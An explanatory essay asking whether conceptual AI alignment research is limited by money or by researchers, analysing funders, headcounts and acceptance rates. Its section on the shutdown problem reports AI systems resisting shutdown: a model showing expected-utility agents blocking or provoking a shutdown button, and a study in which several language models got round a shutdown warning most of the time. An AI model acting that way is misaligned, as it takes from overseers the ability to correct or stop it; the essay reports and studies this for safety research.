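# Is Conceptual AI Alignment Research Limited by Money or by Researchers?

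## Conceptual alignment research and what it means to be limited by money or people

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security, tests for dangerous abilities and public policy. Most alignment researchers train, test and look inside existing language models, and try to correct the problems they find. A much smaller number work mainly with definitions, proofs and arguments. They want to know what it would take for AI systems far more capable than people to pursue intended goals, and they doubt that experiments on current models can settle this. Their work is called conceptual alignment research, following the distinction Adam Shimi (2021) drew between the two approaches in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*.

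The best-known branch of conceptual alignment research is agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, reasoning and decision. An agent here is anything that picks actions because of their consequences. Researchers in and around this branch ask how a system could rewrite its own code without losing its goals, and whether two minds that learn about the same world will form concepts that translate into each other. The field is preparadigmatic, meaning its members have not agreed on problems, methods or tests of progress.

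Conceptual alignment research is a very small field, and people disagree about why. Some funders say they would fund more of it if there were more strong applicants. Critics reply that there are few strong applicants because of past funding, career prospects and mentorship.

### An agent that accepts a shutdown command

One problem gives a fair idea of the work. Anyone who builds a machine wants to be able to switch it off, but a machine that pursues a goal has a reason to stay on, since it achieves nothing once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a small piece of mathematics. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent has a utility function, a rule that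 gives every outcome a score, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. If nobody presses the button, the score measures how well the agent did its job. If somebody does, the agent gets a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. The expected score of a first action is then

$$E = (1-p)\,v + p\,c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the programmers press the button after that action, and $v$ is the job score if they don't.

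Everything turns on the size of $c$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can leave the button alone, for a job score of 10 and an even chance of a press. Or it can sacrifice one point of its job score to interfere, either cutting the chance of a press to 10% or raising it to 90%. The expected scores come out like this:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Interfere to prevent a press | Interfere to cause a press |
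|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 18.1 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent does best by blocking the button if the reward is 0, and by getting it pressed if the reward is 100. The second case could be worse, because an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm so that the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues prove that for any interference of this form, even one that lowers the agent's utility in other ways, a low enough reward makes the agent block the button and a high enough reward makes it provoke a press. As *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses, these results follow directly from maximising expected utility.

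A reward of exactly 10, the most the agent could have earned by carrying on, removes both incentives. But it does not meet all five requirements set by Soares and colleagues: the agent must shut down on command, not prevent the command, not provoke it, build helpers and successors only if they also obey such commands, and otherwise do its job. The indifferent agent fails the requirement about helpers. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that such an agent makes no preparations for a shutdown command, so it may build helpers that ignore one. In 2015, no known design met all five requirements.

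Researchers are still working on the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to rewrite any goal so that the agent meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about helpers. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general obstacle. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably act to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the theorem but doubts how much such arguments show. An agent may have many goals, some of which (respect for human wishes, say) could outweigh staying switched on, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. Thorstad also argues that the proposed remedies greatly reduce performance. After eleven years there are sharper definitions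 and several theorems, but researchers still disagree about whether the problem is as serious as it first looked.

Researchers have also studied the same question experimentally. Thorstad recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions about how to comply removed the behaviour altogether in three leading models. These results tell us about the models and prompts tested, but they leave open what a much more capable agent would do, which is the question the theorems address.

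Someone who works on such theorems needs very little equipment. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes days spent reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to state and prove results. Altair plans no experiments, because powerful agents do not exist yet and current models do not display the phenomenon to be explained. A commenter on the essay calls this a mistake, arguing that humans and current models are both partial agents, and that a theory that explains nothing about either deserves little trust about future machines. Another reader cited ideas that began largely as thought, from Galileo's relativity to Turing machines, and the first commenter replied that those ideas succeeded only after experiments had corrected them.

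Conceptual alignment research costs little more than the researcher's salary. But a funder has no experimental results to judge its quality by, and so must find someone who can evaluate the argument.

### Who does the work, who pays and how

Some of these researchers work at small nonprofits, such as Altair's Dovetail Research and the Alignment Research Center, which tries to give a formal account of what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour. Others work independently and live on stipends, which are grants that cover living costs for a limited period. A few are academics, such as Thornley and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

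Philanthropists provide much of the money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants to individuals from 2017 until its closure was announced in 2026. Governments also fund this research. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's programme seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned. Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists as the programme's funders Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund and two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the AI Security Institute. The institute's own Alignment Project also includes theory on its agenda, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out work on how the training process shapes a system's behaviour in new settings.

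A grant usually starts with an application in which the researcher describes a question, a plan, past work and a budget. Some applications respond to a call for proposals, such as the one Open Philanthropy issued in 2025, with $40 million available across 21 areas of technical safety. A grantmaker, who chooses what the funder pays for, sets aside proposals that are out of scope or plainly weak and examines the rest more closely by reading earlier work, writing to referees or interviewing the applicant. The grantmaker then estimates how much good the grant would do per dollar. If the estimate clears the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant, the proposal goes to whoever has the authority to approve it. The funder pays after legal and financial checks, and an independent researcher may be applying again within a year. Sometimes the funder instead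 picks a gap and recruits someone to fill it, which is called active grantmaking.

All of this takes time from skilled people, so a fund can have money and good applicants and still make few grants.

### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent headcount, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess.

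Very few of the 600 do conceptual work. McAleese counts eight people at the active organisations listed under agent foundations and four at the Alignment Research Center, which is listed separately under theory. These twelve people are 2% of the technical total. With so few people, one organisation's decision can change the total substantially. According to McAleese, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Corrigibility*, closed its agent-foundations work in 2024, and that team had ten people, more than all the remaining groups in the category combined.

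Arb Research counted people by topic instead of by employer. It sorted a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and gave a staff range for many of them. It used only public information and spent roughly two hours on each entry. Nine of the agendas are listed under theory. The figures for eight of them add up to between 14 and 73 people, and the ninth, agent foundations, has no figure.

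That sum could be too high or too low. It leaves out an agenda, but it counts some people twice, since researchers such as John Wentworth appear under more than one heading. Arb Research also classes as theory some work that is close to experimental research on neural networks. Six of the eight ranges are "1–10", which means little more than "a few". For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* gave 1–10 people for Altair's group, Altair wrote in to say that the average over that year was 2, and McAleese lists 5 for 2025. McAleese's figure of twelve is surely too low, because a list of organisations misses independent researchers and most academics. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few dozen people working full time.

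The larger total is also disputed. One reader of McAleese's count noticed that each new edition revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that the method had changed. The 2022 edition assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, while the 2025 edition uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. This raises the figures for past years, so the revisions don't show that the current figure is too low. There is better evidence of an undercount elsewhere. A commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 in the table. Arb Research also estimates that over 500 people, "in some sense", adjust the behaviour of language models in the companies' training teams, which would nearly match McAleese's technical total on its own. Whether their work counts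 as safety research or product development depends on the definition used.

Estimates for a single institution depend just as much on judgement. The discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's 2022 edition, lists 21 research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence but gives a "conservative" estimate of five people, on the grounds that many of the fellows work elsewhere. The 2025 edition gives a figure of 25 for the same centre.

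### A test for the two limits

Saying that a field is "limited by" something is a claim about what would happen if there were a little more of it. The field is limited by money if researchers whom funders judge good enough go unfunded, so extra money would soon produce more good research. It is limited by researchers if everyone funders judge good enough already has funding, so extra money would go unspent or to weaker work.

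This suggests a test at the margin. Take $100,000, very roughly a year of one researcher's time, and ask how much research the field would gain from it. Then ask how much it would gain from one more researcher above the funding bar, with no new money. If $R(B, N)$ is the value of the research that comes from a budget $B$ and a number $N$ of researchers above the bar, the comparison is between

$$R(B + \$100{,}000,\; N) - R(B, N) \quad\text{and}\quad R(B,\; N+1) - R(B, N).$$

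To tell whether money or people are the limit, we have to hold the funding standard fixed, because a funder can always spend more by lowering it. The claim that "there is nobody left to fund" can therefore be true only relative to a particular standard.

Here are two imaginary funds with invented numbers. Every researcher costs $100,000 a year and produces one unit of research, and eight researchers are above the bar in each case.

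| | Annual budget | Researchers funded | Gain from $100,000 more | Gain from one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | $500,000 | 5 of 8 | 1 unit | 0 |
| Fund B | $1,000,000 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 unit |

Fund A turns away three good researchers. If a ninth applied, it would have to turn away one more, whereas more money would let it fund some of them. Fund B has $200,000 left over because it has no more good researchers to fund. Fund A is therefore limited by money and Fund B by researchers, even though both have the same number of researchers of the same quality.

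Real researchers are not equally good, so a fund can be limited by both money and people at the same time. Suppose a third fund has $300,000 and four applicants above its bar, whose work it values at 10, 6, 3 and 2 units. It funds the best three and gets 19 units. With another $100,000 it would also fund the fourth, a gain of 2. If instead the budget stayed the same and another applicant worth 6 units applied, the fund would take that person in place of the one worth 3, a gain of 3. With both the extra money and the extra applicant, the fund would get 25 units, a gain of 6, which is more than the 5 units the two separate gains add up to.

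The result also depends on who the extra researcher is. Someone worth 10 units would add 7, but someone worth 3 would add nothing because the fund could only swap one such person for another. So two people can look at the same accounts and disagree about which limit matters more because one is picturing a typical good applicant and the other an exceptional one.

A field can also be limited by money in one part and by people in another. A small fund that pays stipends may have to refuse good applicants for lack of money, while a large foundation that prefers to support organisations cannot find anyone to lead one. Adding up their budgets would hide both problems. A funder's figures also cover only the people who apply, so they leave out anyone who could do excellent work but never applies.

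### This year and the next ten

The test so far assumes a fixed number of researchers. This is reasonable over one year, because training a mathematician takes longer than that. But over ten years, the number of researchers depends partly on spending, which pays for training, mentors' time and the jobs that make the training worthwhile.

Extending the Fund B example to training requires two more invented assumptions: a year's training costs $100,000, and one trainee in four ends up above the bar. The fund spends its spare $200,000 on two trainees a year. After two years it has a ninth researcher, whose salary takes half of the training money. It can then afford only one trainee a year, so it needs four more years to find a tenth researcher, and from the seventh year salaries use up the entire budget. The fund began with more money than it could spend on research, but now it cannot train anyone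 without a new donation. Even in the first year, when an extra $100,000 would have bought no research, it could have paid for a third trainee and so for a one-in-four chance of another researcher later.

The example makes favorable assumptions about what money can do. If only one trainee in a hundred met the standard, each new researcher would cost $10 million to find, and the fund would do better to keep its $200,000 or spend it on something else. If good trainees need years of attention from an expert, the number of experts limits how fast new researchers can be trained, whatever the budget.

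Some funders hold that conceptual alignment research is limited by researchers. They already support nearly everyone they judge to be above their bar for funding, so another $100,000 would sit unspent or go to work they think too weak, while another strong researcher would soon get a grant. Their critics hold that researchers are scarce because of earlier funding decisions. On this view, funders paid for too few training places and lasting jobs, and capable people went elsewhere, so over ten years the field is limited by money even if some goes unspent today. Some critics also question the bar itself, or funders' ability to tell who is above it.

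Even if both sides fully agreed about a fund's accounts for the current year, they would still disagree about how many capable people a decade of steady spending would attract and whether the funders would recognise those people when they applied.

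## What funders have said about the lack of strong applicants

Some months before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, somebody complained online that the foundation funded surprisingly little technical AI safety research. Peter Favaloro, who makes such grants there, largely agreed and said the foundation had too few technical grantmakers. But Favaloro added that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found.

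This is stronger evidence than a complaint about weak applications, because the team had actively searched. But "shovel-ready" excludes people who would do excellent work after a year of support, or with a colleague to run the project. Favaloro gives no numbers and doesn't describe the search. The remark also covers all of technical AI safety, where conceptual researchers make up a few percent of the people.

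A bolder version of the claim appears in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* (2023), which reproduces a Facebook argument among grantmakers and people who run AI safety projects. One of them, Thomas Larsen, proposed paying independent alignment researchers about $150,000 a year. A reader of the transcript objected that the same money would hire three top professors in Eastern Europe. Another commenter was "pretty confident" that a top professor who wanted $50,000 a year for AI safety work would get it immediately, and that the problem was that such people don't apply. That commenter did not claim to speak for a fund, so this is an informed guess about what funders would do.

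Even if the guess is right and applicants are scarce, there may still be plenty of able people. The reader who had brought up Eastern Europe replied that some people there would make good researchers but know nothing about the problems or the salaries. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson is joining OpenAI to work on AI safety*, a student described a different obstacle, faced by an academic adviser who might take up safety research if somebody paid for it. The student suspected that grants go more easily to people with connections in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind many of these funds, and the adviser's only connection was the student. Another commenter thought that if the adviser could not easily get a grant, the field was short of money after all, but admitted that this was one person and only assumed that there were many others.

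### How the claim has changed with the money

For several years before 2023, grantmakers told John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, that they were short of people and projects and had more than enough money to fund everything they found promising. In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. One funding round, Lightspeed Grants, had apparently received far more applications that passed a basic test of promise than it could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was paying Wentworth's own grant, was reportedly short of money too.

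Wentworth said he was passing on casual conversations. A commenter speaking for the LTFF confirmed that the fund "could use funding right now". Several readers attributed the change to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors. One of them pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants because less money was available.

Another commenter concluded that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than organisations were. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, worth over $70 million in total, while the LTFF made 135, worth about $5 million. The average grant was therefore about $1.3 million at Open Philanthropy and $38,000 at the LTFF. Such a shortage matters for conceptual research because so many of the people who do it work alone and depend on small grants.

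In the Facebook argument, two grantmakers at EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, disagreed about what funders were turning down. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said that funders were already paying for most things worth funding, and that much of what they rejected had "pretty low upside" or seemed harmful to them. Larsen, who evaluated grants there, replied that the bar had risen over the previous year and now excluded some grants that were confidently worth making. Both could be right, since the rejected applications could include both kinds, but more money would have funded the grants Larsen described.

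In January 2025, Benjamin Todd, who had just helped distribute money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. More than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from the foundation Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including the groups around the LessWrong forum and MIRI, which was for years the main home of agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had also judged some organisations to be below its funding bar, and Todd gave "most agent foundations work" as an example. He guessed that many of the groups affected by these decisions could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that in the latest round they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did.

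Suppose the ordinary bar is 10 units of value per $100,000 and the excluded groups face a bar of 20. A $100,000 project worth 15 units gets nothing if it comes from an excluded group, while one worth 11 units from another group gets funded. Extra money from a donor without those restrictions would pay for the better project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to supply some of this money, giving out over $19 million against an original target of $5–15 million, and Todd says gaps remained. But the estimate of 1.5 to 3 comes from one participant, and Todd gives no separate figure for agent foundations.

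Open Philanthropy made a similar point about its own grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025). It told other donors that it could usually recommend them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It also wrote that progress in AI had greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. This was an appeal for money, and most of its examples of restricted opportunities come from policy, where a group may need donors from a particular country or of a particular political leaning.

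A few weeks later the foundation, by now called Coefficient Giving, was again describing a lack of applicants. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its work on AI governance and policy, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most useful activities had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders "don't receive promising applications for most desirable activities". His examples include policy work in neglected countries, software to stop the theft of AI models, systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for verifying treaties. He says the list is incomplete, but nothing on it is conceptual alignment research. He was also looking for founders of organisations, and it isn't clear that this included people who want three years to prove theorems.

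The October appeal is consistent with the search for founders. An existing group can need money because Good Ventures will not support it, while another activity needs a founder because no group is doing it.

Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, with additional grants from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. That is around fourteen times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of grant. This time the shortage was of grantmakers, and the foundation extended the deadline for those jobs because too few people had applied. A funder whose budget grows that fast can run short of good applicants even while their number is rising quickly, so the complaint that funders can't find enough people meant something quite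 different in 2026 than in 2021.

### Conceptual work in the 2025 call

Funders have said very little in public about applicants for conceptual work in particular. Todd's remark about agent foundations is half a sentence. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave $25,000 to the research programme mentions a trend among large funders "away from agent foundations and interpretability" (the study of how neural networks work internally). Both statements are about what funders choose to support, not the quality of applicants.

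The fullest statement is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the call offering $40 million for 21 research areas. The foundation was ready to spend "substantially more" if the applications were good enough. It starred eight areas it was especially eager to fund and put a dagger on three others for which it would set a high bar. Nearly all the starred areas involve experiments on language models, such as looking for inputs that make a model misbehave or testing whether a monitoring system can catch a model that is trying to cheat.

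Four of the areas had room for theoretical or conceptual work:

| Area | Mark | What the foundation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | Ways to calculate the chance of a harmful output too rare to find by sampling |
| Theoretical study of inductive biases | None | Theory of why trained networks behave well or badly in new situations |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Dagger | Careful writing about risks and research plans, and possibly basic research on agency |
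| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people |

The foundation was therefore willing to pay for mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the areas, calls the estimation problem a favourite for "researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds". But the mathematics had to stay close to existing systems, and theorists working on training had to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. The guide also states a general preference for thorough experiments over "doing math or theorizing", except on questions that experiments can't settle, such as what a model would do on every possible input.

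Agent foundations was among the topics marked with a dagger. The guide says that the foundation "may also be interested" in basic research on agency, such as how to recognise an agent, which kinds of superintelligent mind would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI system stores its goals separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in "philosophically challenging domains", and the foundation preferred proposals with some connection to experiments. Elsewhere the call invited people who had "barely thought about" a topic to apply, but this invitation did not extend to newcomers with good ideas about agency.

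The guide gives two reasons for the high bar. The topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the foundation may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The guide repeats both reasons, in almost the same words, for the third dagger, which marks the design of AI models that are easier to understand. That area is engineering, so the foundation was not applying a special rule to philosophy. It doubted the moonshots for a slightly different reason, which was that such plans had not yet made clear progress. All three entries advise anyone who can work in another area to do so.

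This is in some tension with the foundation's stated motives. In its call, the foundation says that many current safety techniques will probably fail on systems much more capable than people, and that better techniques seem to need fundamental research into how AI systems behave. Many researchers in agent foundations would agree and would say that they do this kind of research, but the foundation evidently expected better techniques to come from the theory of neural networks.

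The call was also "partly an experiment" to measure the demand for funding, but it was a poor test for conceptual work. If a foundation tells people that it doubts a topic, may be unable to judge their proposals and would prefer them to apply for something else, then receiving few good proposals on that topic is weak evidence about how many people could have written one. According to the call, the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

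### What "no strong applicants" can mean

A funder who reports a lack of strong applicants may mean that few people can do the work. On this view, those who can are already known and funded, and funders compete for the same people. An expert who reviewed the rejected applications would find little of value, and a gifted newcomer would soon get a grant.

The funder may instead have received few legible proposals, meaning proposals whose merit an outsider can check from publications, credentials and a plan with milestones. Conceptual researchers often can't offer these, because much of their work is finding out what the question is. If legibility is the problem, an expert would find good work among the rejected applications, and funders with different advisers would back different people. Help with writing, or a few months of pay to develop an idea, would then produce more fundable proposals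 from the same pool of researchers.

Or the funder may doubt that the agenda is worth funding. Such a funder would turn down even respected researchers who work on it, so more good applicants would not lead to more grants. But an applicant who switched to a topic the funder favours would look strong.

These are hard to tell apart in practice, because a grantmaker combines them in one estimate. Suppose the expected value of a grant is

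$$V = a \times s \times W,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agenda can lead anywhere, $s$ is the chance that this applicant succeeds if it can, and $W$ is the value of success. Let success be worth 1,000 units and the bar be 10 units (invented numbers again). The applicant then needs $s$ to be at least $0.01/a$.

Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of succeeding if the agenda can work. A grantmaker who understands the mathematics will recognize this, but one who doesn't has to rely partly on what applicants are usually like. If the usual applicant has a 5% chance and the grantmaker's estimate falls halfway between the two, that estimate is 32.5%.

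| Chance that the agenda can work | Chance of success the applicant needs | Grantmaker who follows the mathematics | Grantmaker who cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Funds | Funds |
| 2% | 50% | Funds | Rejects |
| 0.5% | 200% | Rejects | Rejects |

In the last row, no applicant can ever be good enough. In the middle row, a grantmaker who can't follow the mathematics will sincerely report that no strong applicant came forward. A grantmaker who was better informed, or more hopeful about the agenda, would have judged the rejected researcher strong enough.

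The wording of the 2025 call fits this middle row fairly well. The remark about tractability amounts to a low value of $a$, and in the remark about expertise the foundation admits that it may misjudge $s$. One would expect a funder with both problems to demand a strong record, as the foundation did. The foundation does not say in the call that few able people exist. It also had not ruled out the field altogether, since it helps fund Vanessa Kosoy's programme.

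Critics mostly say that funders overlook strong applicants whose merit is hard to see from outside. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* describes Open Philanthropy as "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and urges it to hire some of the very few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits. It also asks the British government's Alignment Project to add agent foundations to its list of areas. The reviewer has helped several projects raise money and has friends who live on such grants, but reports never having received a salary from any of the funders reviewed. The review names no rejected proposal that later turned out well, though a few such cases would be the best evidence for this explanation.

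Some evidence against a general shortage of able people comes from a neighbouring field. Forethought, a research group that studies how society might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI, does conceptual work without much mathematics. Its head wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that a hiring round had gone well enough that the group might soon have more people worth hiring than it could afford. So an organisation can find good applicants for non-experimental work. But the round was still under way, the post was a request for donations, and someone who writes well about strategy may not be able to prove theorems about agents.

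The result of the test at the margin depends on which explanation is right. If few able people exist, the field is limited by researchers. If a funder rejects good people because their proposals are hard to read, the field has more good researchers than that funder's statements suggest. If the funder doubts the agenda, neither another $100,000 in its budget nor another applicant would lead to a grant. A donor with more faith in the agenda could look at the same rejected applicants and conclude that the field is limited by money, and would be correct by their own standard.

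### The case for a high bar

Funders have good reasons to be strict here. Agent foundations has had some years of serious funding, and the foundation's complaint that progress has been "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems" is hard to dismiss. The work on shutdown described earlier has produced clean theorems but no design that anyone uses. Funders could instead support work that is easier to check. For example, a good mathematician estimating rare misbehaviour will find out fairly soon whether a method works, by comparing its estimates with the true rate on cases common enough to count.

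Funders who can't judge proposals well are likely to fund many bad ones if they set a low bar. For example, a grantmaker might receive 100 proposals, five of which would lead to something, and approve four of those five. In an area where experiments expose most bad ideas, the grantmaker might wrongly approve 5% of the others, or about five proposals, so nearly half of the grants would be good. If ideas are harder to check and the grantmaker wrongly approves 20% of the others, it would make 19 bad grants along with the same four good ones. Only about one grant in six would then be worth making, even though the applicants are just as able. A funder that knows its judgement is weak may reasonably ask for a strong record and accept that it will miss some good applicants.

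Bad grants may also do harm beyond wasting money. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said in the Facebook argument that a substantial fraction of rejected applications, though far from all, seemed harmful in expectation. Zabel was speaking of all projects meant to protect the long-term future, and it is easier to see how a clumsy lobbying campaign could do harm than how unsuccessful mathematical research could. Others in the argument distrusted this reasoning because it tends to leave decisions with a few large funders.

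For theory, the more plausible harm is to the field's standards. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that typical researchers, not the best ones, determine which work a field admires. Cancer research can survive many poor projects because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no such trial, so if easy money brought in many people doing useless work, they would referee each other's papers and applications, and good researchers would have to please them. Another commenter answered that alignment had fewer researchers than even a small field like linguistics, and was far from the size at which more money stops helping. The original argument was about a government spending $100 billion, and it is a much weaker objection to doubling a field of a few dozen people.

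A high bar also does more harm in a field where nobody can have much of a record yet. Funders can find out whether an unproven person is promising for less money than a full grant. For moonshots, the funder behind the 2025 call expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, long enough to write an idea up properly and discuss it with advisers. It did not offer these grants for research on agency.

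## What acceptance rates and applicant pools can show

A funder's acceptance rate, the share of applications it agrees to fund, seems like a way to check what the funder says about its applicants. When a fund rejects four out of five applicants, some people conclude that it is short of money, and others that most of its applicants are weak.

A fund can have the same acceptance rate whether it is short of money or short of good applicants. For example, two funds might each receive 100 applications and make 20 grants of $100,000. Fund X judges 50 of its applicants to be above its bar but runs out of money after 20 grants. Fund Y judges only 20 to be above its bar, funds them all and has $1 million left. If a newsletter then mentions both funds and each receives another 100 applications, all below its bar, both acceptance rates fall from 20% to 10%, although neither fund's budget nor its number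 of good applicants has changed.

| | Fund X | Fund Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the bar | 50 | 20 |
| Grants made | 20 | 20 |
| Money left | None | $1 million |
| Acceptance rate with 100 applications | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate with 100 weak applications added | 10% | 10% |
| Good grants that another $100,000 would pay for | 1 | 0 |

The newsletter halves both rates, but Fund X is still limited by money and Fund Y by researchers. In general, if a fund can afford $G$ grants and $Q$ of its $A$ applications are above the bar, then

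$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\min(G, Q)}{A}.$$

The fund is limited by money if $G$ is smaller than $Q$, and by researchers if $Q$ is smaller. The acceptance rate depends on the smaller number and on how many hopeless applications arrive, but we can't tell from the rate which number is smaller.

Able people who never apply don't affect the rate. Suppose 30 people would clear Fund Y's bar but have never heard of it. If ten of them apply, Fund Y can spend its $1 million on them, and its rate rises from 20% to 27% (30 of 110). If ten equally good people apply to Fund X, it can't make any more grants, and its rate falls to 18%. So good new applicants raise the rate at a fund short of researchers and lower it at a fund short of money.

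### Rates that funders have published

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, according to its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Over the next eleven months, it accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%, according to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Both reports also give rates that exclude desk rejections, the applications that managers dismiss without a full review. Those rates are 50.0% and 23.7%.

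The acceptance rate roughly halved, and much of the fall can be traced to lower spending. The fund paid out about $760,000 a month in the first period and $490,000 a month in the second. The average grant stayed at $37,000–38,000, so the fund made fewer grants. The share of desk rejections fell from about 25% to 19%, so irrelevant applications don't explain the change. Growth in applications doesn't explain it either, since the fund received about 75 a month in the second period, compared with 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

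The managers also raised their bar, first at the end of 2022, when there was less money for such projects in general, and then several more times in 2023 as the fund's own cash ran low. By their own numerical ratings, the first rise would have ruled out 28% of the grants they made earlier in 2022. With the same applicants, that alone would lower an acceptance rate of 37.4% to roughly 27%. Zhang and colleagues say the bar peaked around September 2023, after which new donations allowed the fund to lower it again. The two acceptance rates alone would be equally consistent with applicants getting worse.

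Lightspeed Grants, the 2023 round that John Wentworth heard was short of money, had a much larger gap between requests and budget. In the discussion of *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the round's organiser, Oliver Habryka, expected more good applications than it could pay for. About 600 requests arrived, for a total of $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the maximum they asked for. The original budget of $5 million was about 3% of the $150 million requested. One rejected applicant concluded from this that the round could fund only 3% of applications, but the share of applications it could fund may have been quite different from the share of money.

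Habryka's own estimate is more useful. Habryka found $15–20 million of grants that would have met the bar used in earlier rounds elsewhere, thought more time might have turned up another $5–10 million, and expected to distribute $5–10 million. So only 10–13% of the money requested was for projects that Habryka identified as good enough, and the round could pay for between a quarter and two-thirds of those. A fund can therefore have too little money for all its good applications even when most applications are weak. However, the estimate comes from one evaluator and covers every kind of project in the round.

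The British government's Alignment Project is more relevant to theorists because it asked for work in computational complexity theory, among other areas. One of the awards listed in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* is for a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. It therefore funded less than 7.5% of all applications but 59% of those it shortlisted.

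The institute gives one application count for all fields, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate for theory. Researchers in agent foundations also had little reason to apply, since the list of areas left out their topic, an omission the reviewer of AI safety funders complained about.

The Alignment Project's budget is more informative than its acceptance rate. The call opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later added £12 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million in awards, so the extra money was awarded too. At the average of about £450,000 per project, the original budget would have covered about 33 of the 60 funded projects. This is good evidence that a broad alignment call can put more money to use within a year. It is weaker evidence about the 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded, which may have been good projects that the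 budget couldn't cover or bad ones that the reviewers rejected.

Some funders explain why they reject applicants. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, which funds many kinds of projects, awarded 42 grants from 654 applications, a rate of 6.4%. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they could not examine them closely enough, and others because of conflicts of interest, a poor fit with the programme's approach or a lack of money. The post doesn't give the number of applications in each group, so readers can't tell how much a larger budget would have helped.

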